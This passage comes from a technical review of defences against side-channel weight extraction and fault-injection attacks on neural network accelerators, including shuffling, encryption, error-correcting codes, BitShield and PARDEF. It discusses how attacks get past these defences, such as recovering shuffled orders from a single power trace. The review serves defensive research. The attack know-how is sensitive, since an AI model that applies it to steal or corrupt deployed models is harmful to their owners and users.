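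The tests in *BlackJack* can't show whether shuffling stops an attacker from copying the weights. For a neuron with 16 weights, 30 recordings were enough without shuffling, but with shuffling the attack failed at both 200 and 1,000. The square rule also predicts these failures, since it puts the requirement at 16² × 30 = 7,680 recordings.

The shuffling circuit proposed in *BlackJack* also allows fewer orders than a full shuffle. It divides the multiplications into 16 groups, then repeatedly picks a group at random and does the next multiplication in that group's usual sequence, so the first multiplication is always the first in one of the groups. The largest layer tested had 5,670 weights per neuron, but an attacker who looked only at a neuron's first multiplication would have 16 weights to consider.

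*Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (Brosch, Probst and Sigl, 2022) concluded from measurements on a microcontroller that shuffling would make an attack on a commonly used network infeasible in a reasonable time. Puškáč and colleagues cite an estimate from that paper that attacking a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million recordings. This is a serious obstacle, but the number is far below a factorial count such as 15! × 10!, which is about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. At the speed assumed in *BlackJack*, 47 million recordings would take 13 hours.

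Puškáč and colleagues' experiment is the clearest comparison of attacks with and without shuffling. Their network had layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, and the attacker tried to recover a weight of 1.43 from 401 possible values. The attack succeeded with a few hundred recordings when the chip did not shuffle, but failed even with 50,000 when the chip shuffled the seven multiplications in each neuron of the first hidden layer.

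That is better protection than the square rule predicts. Under the rule, an attacker would need about 49 times as many recordings, or perhaps 10,000 to 25,000. The correlations had also stopped changing much by then, so more recordings might not have helped this attack. But the attack examined each moment separately and didn't add up the seven multiplications. Puškáč and colleagues leave other ways of processing the recordings to future work, and note that attackers can generally overcome defences of this type with enough measurements.

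Despite the defence, the attacker could still recover the weight's sign, probably because most of the numbers in the calculation were positive. She could also count the layers and neurons from the recordings. The time a neuron takes can reveal its activation function. In measurements cited in *BlackJack*, the common sigmoid function took about 32 times as long as ReLU, and shuffling the multiplications doesn't hide this difference. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023), in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed varying the timing instead.

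The most serious weakness is that the divisions in the standard shuffling program can reveal the shuffled order. In *BlackJack*, a classifier identified the random numbers from a single recording with 100% accuracy. The attacker could then restore each recording to its usual order and attack it as if the chip had not shuffled. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues had already warned in their study of AES that earlier work overstated the security of shuffling.

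All these experiments used microcontrollers, which perform one multiplication at a time. Channel shuffling might give an FPGA accelerator some of the same protection. VTA processes blocks of 16 input and 16 output channels, so in a layer with 64 of each, shuffling would put a given weight in a given block one time in 16. The square rule suggests an attacker would then need 256 times as many recordings. Even without shuffling, the other 255 products in the block make each reading noisier. Luo and colleagues didn't measure any of this.

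### What encryption adds

Encryption protects against eavesdropping more directly than shuffling does. If the weights are encrypted on the link, an attacker who records all the traffic cannot read them without the key, whatever order they are sent in. Zhu and colleagues listed encryption first among the defences against their attack, but noted in 2020 that ordinary graphics processors lacked the circuits to decrypt the traffic.

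Rakin and colleagues considered protecting weights in main memory with Intel's SGX, which encrypts selected data before they leave the processor. The DeepSteal attacker would then learn only encrypted bits. But programs inside SGX ran several times slower, and under Windows it could effectively protect only 96 megabytes, enough for an 8-bit ResNet-18 but not for a language model. These figures are from 2021 and concern one product, so they are weak evidence of how much encryption would slow programs or limit memory on newer hardware.

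The encryption itself can be fast. Rakin and colleagues give a figure of eight clock cycles per 16 bytes for AES instructions. At that rate, ResNet-18's 11.7 million bytes would take about 2 milliseconds at 3 GHz, while DeepShuffle took 12.1 milliseconds to shuffle the same network. The two figures are for different processors, and an accelerator would need its own decryption circuit because the weights have to stay encrypted until they reach the chip. A language model with eight billion one-byte weights would take 1.3 seconds per token on one processor core, so a large model would need dedicated circuits or many cores.

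Encryption doesn't help against power analysis, because the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them. It doesn't stop duplication faults either. If the decryption depends on a package's position, a copy in the wrong slot would decrypt to meaningless numbers, which might do more harm than the original fault. An attacker may also be able to work out the sizes of the layers from how much data passes over an encrypted link and when.

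Shuffling has a further limit when an attacker has physical access to the memory bus. Memory encryption that scrambles only the data leaves the addresses readable. Some schemes also encrypt the same data at the same address to the same block every time, so the attacker could recognise a block whenever it crossed the bus. She couldn't read the weights from this, but with DeepShuffle running she could follow the order of the channels during each inference and time a fault to hit the one she wanted.

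## What can a defence achieve without retraining, and what does it leave undone?

Encryption and shuffling leave the trained weights as they are, so a wrong weight that reaches the calculation does as much harm as before. An owner could instead train the network to tolerate wrong weights, but there are practical reasons not to.

### Why owners avoid retraining

Many people who run a network didn't train it, and may have neither the training data nor the computing power to do so. In the 2021 conference paper *Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification*, Feng, Ye and colleagues consider a phone that sends its network to an FPGA in the cloud. They argue that the phone shouldn't have to retrain the network just because the FPGA needs protection.

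In *BITSHIELD* (2025), Chen, Yuan and colleagues point out that a retrained network doesn't give quite the same answers as the original, and that attackers may be able to exploit the differences. They also note that current compilers can't turn some hardened networks into standalone programs. One example is Aegis, which attaches an extra classifier after each layer and takes the answer from one chosen at random, so the attacker doesn't know which layers will determine the answer.

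Retraining can also reduce accuracy. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) compares its own method, PARDEF, which needs no retraining, with Aegis and two defences that use binary weights, BIN and RA-BNN. The last four columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when there is no attack.

| Network and test data | Undefended | BIN | RA-BNN | Aegis | PARDEF |
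|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 92.88% | −10.17 | −7.67 | −17.20 | −1.64 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.57% | −7.44 | −3.30 | −6.67 | −2.08 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 67.02% | −14.97 | −10.69 | −11.96 | −4.90 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 72.36% | −24.72 | −7.07 | −11.35 | −5.27 |
| ResNet32, Tiny-ImageNet | 53.93% | −9.29 | −17.94 | −4.73 | −2.48 |
| VGG16, Tiny-ImageNet | 61.27% | −12.33 | −7.75 | −8.65 | −3.86 |

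These figures may make the older methods look worse than they are. For the first row, Aegis's designers reported a loss of 1.26 points, while Duan and colleagues measured 17.20.

Retraining can add a lot of protection. A binary weight is either +1 or −1, so a flipped bit can reverse its sign but can't turn it into a huge number. According to *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024), RA-BNN's designers claim that an attacker needs over 125 times as many flips, though the network becomes four times as large. Nobody seems to have tried duplication faults on binary networks. A 128-bit package would hold 128 binary weights, so each fault would replace more weights, but about half the replacements would be right by chance if the two signs were equally common.

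### What random faults still do

A shuffled fault still lands on some weight. If $A(f)$ is the network's average accuracy after $f$ faults, then in general

$$A_{chosen}(f) \leq A_{shuffled}(f) \leq A_{random}(f)$$

Shuffling can protect a network only up to a limit set by how well the network tolerates random faults. It reaches that limit only if the attacker can learn nothing useful about where to aim, and it can't raise the limit.

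Better shuffling could in principle protect some networks well, such as VGG-11 and ResNet-20, which lost little accuracy to random duplication faults in tests by Rakin and colleagues. MobileNetV2 may be harder to protect, since it failed after one chosen fault and, even with DeepShuffle, after 20. If a hit on any critical weight ruins the network, those weights would have to occupy about 14% of the places where faults can land for 20 random faults to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. The true share may be lower, because smaller errors can add up and the attacker's search may have found the weakest layers. But if it is close to 14%, no reordering will protect the network. A test of purely random faults on MobileNetV2 would settle the matter, but neither *Deep-Dup* nor DeepShuffle includes one.

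To do better than this limit, a defender has to make individual weights matter less, or keep wrong weights out of the calculation.

### Keeping sensitive layers on the chip

A duplication fault in transit can't corrupt weights that never leave the chip. Rakin and colleagues therefore repeated the targeted attack after protecting ResNet-20's three most vulnerable layers (the first two and the last) and some of VGG-11's critical layers. In a separate test, they doubled the channels throughout each network, which quadruples the number of weights. The table shows how many faults the attacker needed to make the network misclassify at least 98% of one class.

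| Network | No defence | Sensitive layers on chip | Four times as many weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 14 | 29 | 21 |
| VGG-11 | 63 | 141 | 84 |

Protecting three layers worked better than enlarging the whole network and took far fewer resources. In the standard ResNet-20, those layers hold about 3,400 of the 270,000 weights, a little over 1%. The larger networks need four times the memory and transfers, and the owner would normally have to train them from scratch.

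Neither measure stopped the attack, because the search found other weights to corrupt. The smaller differences may also be partly due to chance. In repeated simulations where 80% of faults succeeded, the same kind of attack on an undefended ResNet-20 took 23.8 faults on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8. A rise from 14 to 21 is barely larger than that standard deviation. VGG-11's results varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so its increases are more convincing.

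On-chip storage should complement shuffling, because shuffling protected ResNet-20's first layer poorly when the attacker concentrated on it. The DeepShuffle prototype already had a similar arrangement by accident, because VTA runs two layers on a separate processor. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how much this contributed to the protection.

### Spreading the importance of a weight

Forget and Rewire makes a transformer's most important weights matter less. Suppose a unit computes $y = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3$, where $w_1$ matters most and $x_2$ is nearly always close to zero. The defender gives up the second connection and uses it for a copy of $w_1$, with half of $x_1$ going to each copy:

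$$y' = \frac{x_1}{2} w_1 + \frac{x_1}{2} w_1 + x_3 w_3$$

The output is almost the same as before. An error of size $\delta$ in one copy of $w_1$ now changes the output by $x_1\delta/2$ rather than $x_1\delta$. An attacker who ranks weights by gradient may now pick $w_3$ instead.

According to *FaRAccel* (Nazari, Saber Latibari and colleagues, 2025), this method makes bit-flip attacks 1.4 to 4.2 times less successful and usually lowers accuracy by less than 2%. It needs no retraining, but the defender needs a batch of typical inputs to identify which connections are important and which are nearly idle. Unlike channel shuffling, it also changes the network slightly, because $x_2$ isn't always exactly zero.

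In software, the rerouting delays the network in proportion to the number of rewired weights. Nazari and colleagues therefore designed an FPGA accelerator that does the rerouting in hardware. A small table on the chip lists exceptions for at most 15% of each output's inputs. For each multiplication, a selector chooses the ordinary weight, a copy scaled in advance by a half or a third, or zero. The multipliers keep working at their normal rate. The design ran up to 15 times as fast as the software version, but that version was written in Python and was already slow, so the comparison gives little indication of how much slower the design is than an undefended accelerator.

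Forget and Rewire might also help against duplication faults, although it was tested only against bit flips. The two copies of an important weight would have to be sent in different packages, or one fault could replace both. Forget and Rewire would complement shuffling, because it raises the random-fault limit, which shuffling can't change.

### Making each flip count for less

DeepNcode, by Velčický and colleagues, protects stored weights by changing how memory represents them. In an ordinary 4-bit format, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so a single flip turns one into the other. DeepNcode stores these two values as the 7-bit codewords 0101110 and 1010001, which differ in every position, so the same change takes seven flips. Only 16 of the 128 possible 7-bit patterns are valid, and any two of them differ in at least three bits, so the decoder can detect any one or two flips in a weight.

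To choose the codewords, Velčický and colleagues ran 7,500 attacks on unprotected networks. In the 8-bit networks, 80.4% of the altered weights had their top bit changed, so the researchers gave the most different codewords to pairs of numbers that differ only in that bit.

For 8-bit networks, the shortest code uses 12 bits per weight. It raised the average number of bit flips in an untargeted attack from 19 to 223 for ResNet-20 and from 106 to 1,042 for VGG-11. The method needs no retraining or data and doesn't affect accuracy, but it takes 50% more memory. The codes for 4-bit networks take 75% to 125% more.

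Velčický and colleagues took the weight changes from attacks on unprotected networks and counted how many flips the same changes would take in the new code. They didn't attack the encoded networks themselves, and an attacker who knew the code could look for changes that need fewer flips. Turning −8 into 7, the largest change possible in four bits, takes four flips in the ordinary format but only three in the 7-bit code. The code guarantees that an attacker needs at least three flips for each weight changed without detection, but it doesn't guarantee the sevenfold or twelvefold increase that the averages suggest.

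Decoding ResNet-20 takes 37% as long as an inference. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding only once every 1,000 inferences, because they estimate that even the easiest attack on the encoded network would take more than 11 seconds. They seem to have multiplied the number of bit flips by the flipping speed instead of dividing by it. At their figure of 0.31 flips a second, the 36 flips needed for that attack would take about two minutes. But that speed comes from an older attack, and newer ones can be much faster. Between decodings, the accelerator needs a decoded copy of the weights. If that copy is in ordinary memory, an attacker can flip its bits as easily as if the weights had never been encoded.

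DeepNcode doesn't help against duplication faults. The duplicated package consists entirely of valid codewords, so the decoder has nothing to object to.

### Detecting wrong weights from their effects

Siamese path verification, the method of Feng and colleagues, adds copies of selected units in a network's fully connected layers. A unit and its copy have the same weights and inputs, so their outputs $y$ and $\tilde y$ should be equal. Later units compare them. Because ReLU would erase a negative difference, the comparison uses two units, one for each sign:

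$$\max(0, \tilde y - y) + \max(0, y - \tilde y) = |y - \tilde y|$$

Further connections with a weight of 1 carry the result to the network's output, where a nonzero value means that a weight has changed. The other added weights are zero, so the original answers don't change. The method needs no retraining, and the defender can choose which units to copy without any data, by looking for large weights.

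Feng and colleagues ran a small network for reading handwritten digits on an FPGA. An attack that changed 7% of the largest weights pushed accuracy below 50%. They then copied 20% of the first two layers and 60% of the last, which adds roughly a fifth to the number of weights. This took over 60% less time than running a complete second network. But they assumed that the chosen weights were protected and measured the resulting accuracy. They don't report how often comparing the copies with the originals caught a fault, or what the system did afterwards. They also used an abstract model of faults, not a physical attack.

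The method could suit duplication faults, since a fault in one copy's package would normally leave the other copy intact. Feng and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, picking different units at random each time the owner uploads the network, which would make the check a moving target.

BitShield covers faults in a network's program instructions, which most defences of the weights ignore. A compiler can turn a network into a standalone program, whose instructions sit in memory along with the weights. Chen and colleagues compiled 13 networks and flipped every bit of each program's instructions, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the flips reduced accuracy to guessing. For the three quantised networks, the share was between 0.52% and 2.17%. Defences written in software have the same weakness, because a single flip can make the program skip the check. The program that shuffles DeepShuffle's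 pointers would have it too.

BitShield looks at how the network reaches its answer. It calculates the gradient that would push the answer back towards a blind guess, and measures the total size of that gradient in the last layer. For an ordinary classifier, this works out as

$$\lVert g \rVert_1 = \lVert y - u \rVert_1 \, \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where $y$ contains the class probabilities, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $h$ contains the last layer's inputs. The value is high when the network is confident and its last layer receives strong signals. Before deployment, the defender records the range of values that the training images produce and widens it somewhat. A value outside this range sets off the alarm.

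To protect the check itself, BitShield scrambles some of the numbers the check needs, and can unscramble them only with a checksum of the program's current instructions. If an attacker has changed the instructions, the checksum is wrong, so the calculation gives the wrong result and is likely to trigger the alarm. Additional checks before each layer stop the program early.

Chen and colleagues tested BitShield against three attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Two altered instructions and one altered weights. BitShield caught an average of 97.51% of the attacks and added 2.47% to the running time. The network needs no retraining, but the owner must have the training images or similar ones, so some owners who cannot retrain cannot use BitShield either. Judging from the formula, an attack could also stay within the normal range if it replaced one confident answer with another equally confident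 one.

BitShield runs on ordinary processors, and Chen and colleagues tested it only against flipped bits. In principle it could also monitor an accelerator for duplication faults, because it needs only the last layer's inputs and outputs. On VTA, the separate processor already has access to both.

### Checking each package as it arrives

All these methods leave the transfer unprotected. A more direct defence against duplication faults would be for the accelerator to check that it has received the right package. Neither *Deep-Dup* nor DeepShuffle tests such a check, so the estimates below are calculated rather than measured.

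A checksum of each package's contents would not be enough. If the receiver records package $D_k$ twice, the second copy comes with $D_k$'s own checksum, and the two match. The check has to depend on the position as well. The owner could store with each package a short tag

$$t_k = H(k, v, D_k)$$

where $H$ is a function that produces a fixed number of bits, $k$ is the package's position in the network, and $v$ is the version of the weights. When $D_k$ turns up in position $k+1$, the accelerator calculates $H(k+1, v, D_k)$ and finds that it doesn't match. With a tag of $c$ bits, a wrong package passes by chance about once in $2^c$ cases.

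The version number stops an attacker who can write to memory from restoring an old set of weights along with its tags, which were valid before the owner updated the network. If the chip keeps the current version number, the old tags no longer match. This protection matters little against duplication faults, since the weights are normally the same in every inference. If the attacker can choose what to write, $H$ must also use a secret key, or she could calculate a valid tag for her own weights. An attacker who can only duplicate packages can't choose what to write, so a simple function without a key would be enough.

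An 8-bit tag on every 128-bit package would add 6.25% to the traffic and let through one wrong package in 256. Tagging larger pieces would add less traffic. Rakin and colleagues sent the weights in one-kilobyte bursts of 256 packages when they tested how often faults succeed. A 4-byte tag for each burst would add 0.4% and miss about one fault in four billion. For ResNet-50, the tags would take up about 90 kilobytes.

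When a tag doesn't match, the accelerator can fetch the burst again. This takes about 1.7 microseconds at one package per cycle of a 150 MHz clock, plus the memory's response time. Repeating 175 bursts, one for each fault in the white-box attack on ResNet-50, would add about 0.3 milliseconds to a 588-millisecond inference. The attacker could strike again during the repeat, since she can cause a fault roughly every 0.65 microseconds. She might then delay or prevent the answer, but she could no longer change it undetected.

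The check would have to examine the contents of the buffer, because a fault could still occur between an earlier check and the final write. Its circuits would also share the power supply that the attacker manipulates, so they would need enough timing margin to work correctly when the voltage drops. The check would not protect against errors in the calculation, such as those that Ordoñez and Yang caused by disturbing the clock.

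Software checks suggest that the calculations needn't take long. Velčický and colleagues describe two that compare the weights in memory with a stored record while the network is in use. RADAR keeps a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights, and its designers claim that it detects 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18 with less than 1% extra computation and 5.6 kilobytes of memory. The corresponding figures for HASHTAG are 100%, 0.01% and 1.8 kilobytes. But a check on the copy in memory would miss a duplication fault, because that copy is still correct. Velčický and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can reach the checksum can defeat RADAR with one more bit flip.

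If a position check works as well in practice as in theory, it would protect both compact and large networks, because it would keep the wrong weights out of the calculation. Shuffling would then add little protection against duplication faults. It would still be useful on accelerators whose circuits the owner can't change, but the owner of an FPGA design usually can change them.

### Which defences belong together?

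PARDEF, the most thorough test of combined defences, has three parts. The first reorders the network's channels according to a secret key and rescales some of them, following much the same rules as DeepShuffle. The second stores the weights as 8-bit numbers with an error-correcting code, which can repair some flipped bits when the program loads the network. The third adds slight random noise to the weights at each inference, runs the network five times and averages the results. If the two most likely classes are too close, it runs the network 25 times and takes a vote.

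Duan and colleagues removed the defence's parts one by one on ResNet32 with CIFAR-10 and measured how many of the network's correct answers each kind of attack turned into wrong ones.

| Parts in use | Flipped bits | Changes to whole channels | Small changes to many weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22.1% | 18.4% | 15.7% |
| Code and noise | 39.8% | 67.6% | 33.4% |
| Reordering and noise | 68.9% | 34.1% | 29.6% |
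| Reordering and code | 41.2% | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| Reordering only | 74.9% | 46.7% | 53.4% |
| Code only | 56.4% | 82.7% | 50.8% |
| Noise only | 77.8% | 74.6% | 37.2% |

Each of the three parts was most useful against a different attack, and all three together did better than any pair. Reordering alone was a poor defence against bit flips. This fits the general argument about shuffling, since PARDEF keeps the same order until the owner changes the key, and the attacker can study the reordered network for as long as she likes.

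It is harder to explain why reordering helps so much against an attack that changes whole channels. Duan and colleagues say that reordering breaks up the structure this attack relies on, but their attacker can calculate gradients on the reordered network, where the most sensitive channels have moved but are just as sensitive as before. The rescaling may account for some of the effect, or the attack may have depended on the original order in a way that a better attack wouldn't.

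An attacker who adapted to all three parts of the defence at once did much better. Across the six combinations of network and test data, flipping bits spoiled 42% to 50% of the correct answers, compared with 71% to 85% without the defence. Changing whole channels spoiled 49% to 70%, compared with 80% to 93%.

Some of these attacks might also fail in practice because PARDEF is supposed to refuse to load a network if its error-correcting code detects a damaged block it can't repair. In a test with 50 flips, the code repaired 64% to 70% of the damaged blocks and detected nearly all the others, so many attacks would stop the network from starting instead of making it give wrong answers. The success rates seem to have been calculated as if the network ran anyway.

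PARDEF's main weakness for an accelerator is that it protects only the stored file. When Duan and colleagues flipped 75 bits before loading, the attacks turned 44% to 49% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 68% to 75% when they flipped the same number after loading. PARDEF's code runs only once, at loading, so it can't detect RowHammer attacks on a running network or duplication faults, which both happen later.

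PARDEF needs no retraining, but the owner needs some clean images to decide when an answer is too uncertain and, ideally, a protected part of the processor to hold the key. Typical running time rose by up to 7%, but if an attacker could make every input look uncertain, inference would take about four times as long. Duan and colleagues also tried PARDEF on two small vision transformers, where it cut the success rate of bit-flip attacks from 90–97% to 36–44%. They left large language models to future work.

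The owner can change PARDEF's key without retraining, which would turn it into a slow moving-target defence, but its tests don't cover this. HammerDodger pairs shuffling with a monitor that reloads damaged weights. DeepNcode would be a natural addition to HammerDodger because its codewords can be moved unchanged, and invalid ones would reveal damage that the monitor's 20 stored images might miss. Nazari and colleagues recommend combining Forget and Rewire with NeuroPots, which plants decoy weights in the network and checks them for changes.

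Against duplication faults, a defender who can't add a position check could keep the first layers on the chip, spread importance across the remaining weights, and shuffle the transfers. Each step addresses a weakness the others leave, but nobody seems to have tested all three together. If the defender can add a check, channel shuffling interferes with it, because moving channels individually puts them in different packages and the stored tags no longer match. A total of all the weights in a layer would still work, since reordering the weights doesn't change it. This check would miss a fault only if the lost package and its replacement had the same total. However, the accelerator would have to fetch the whole layer again whenever the layer totals disagreed.
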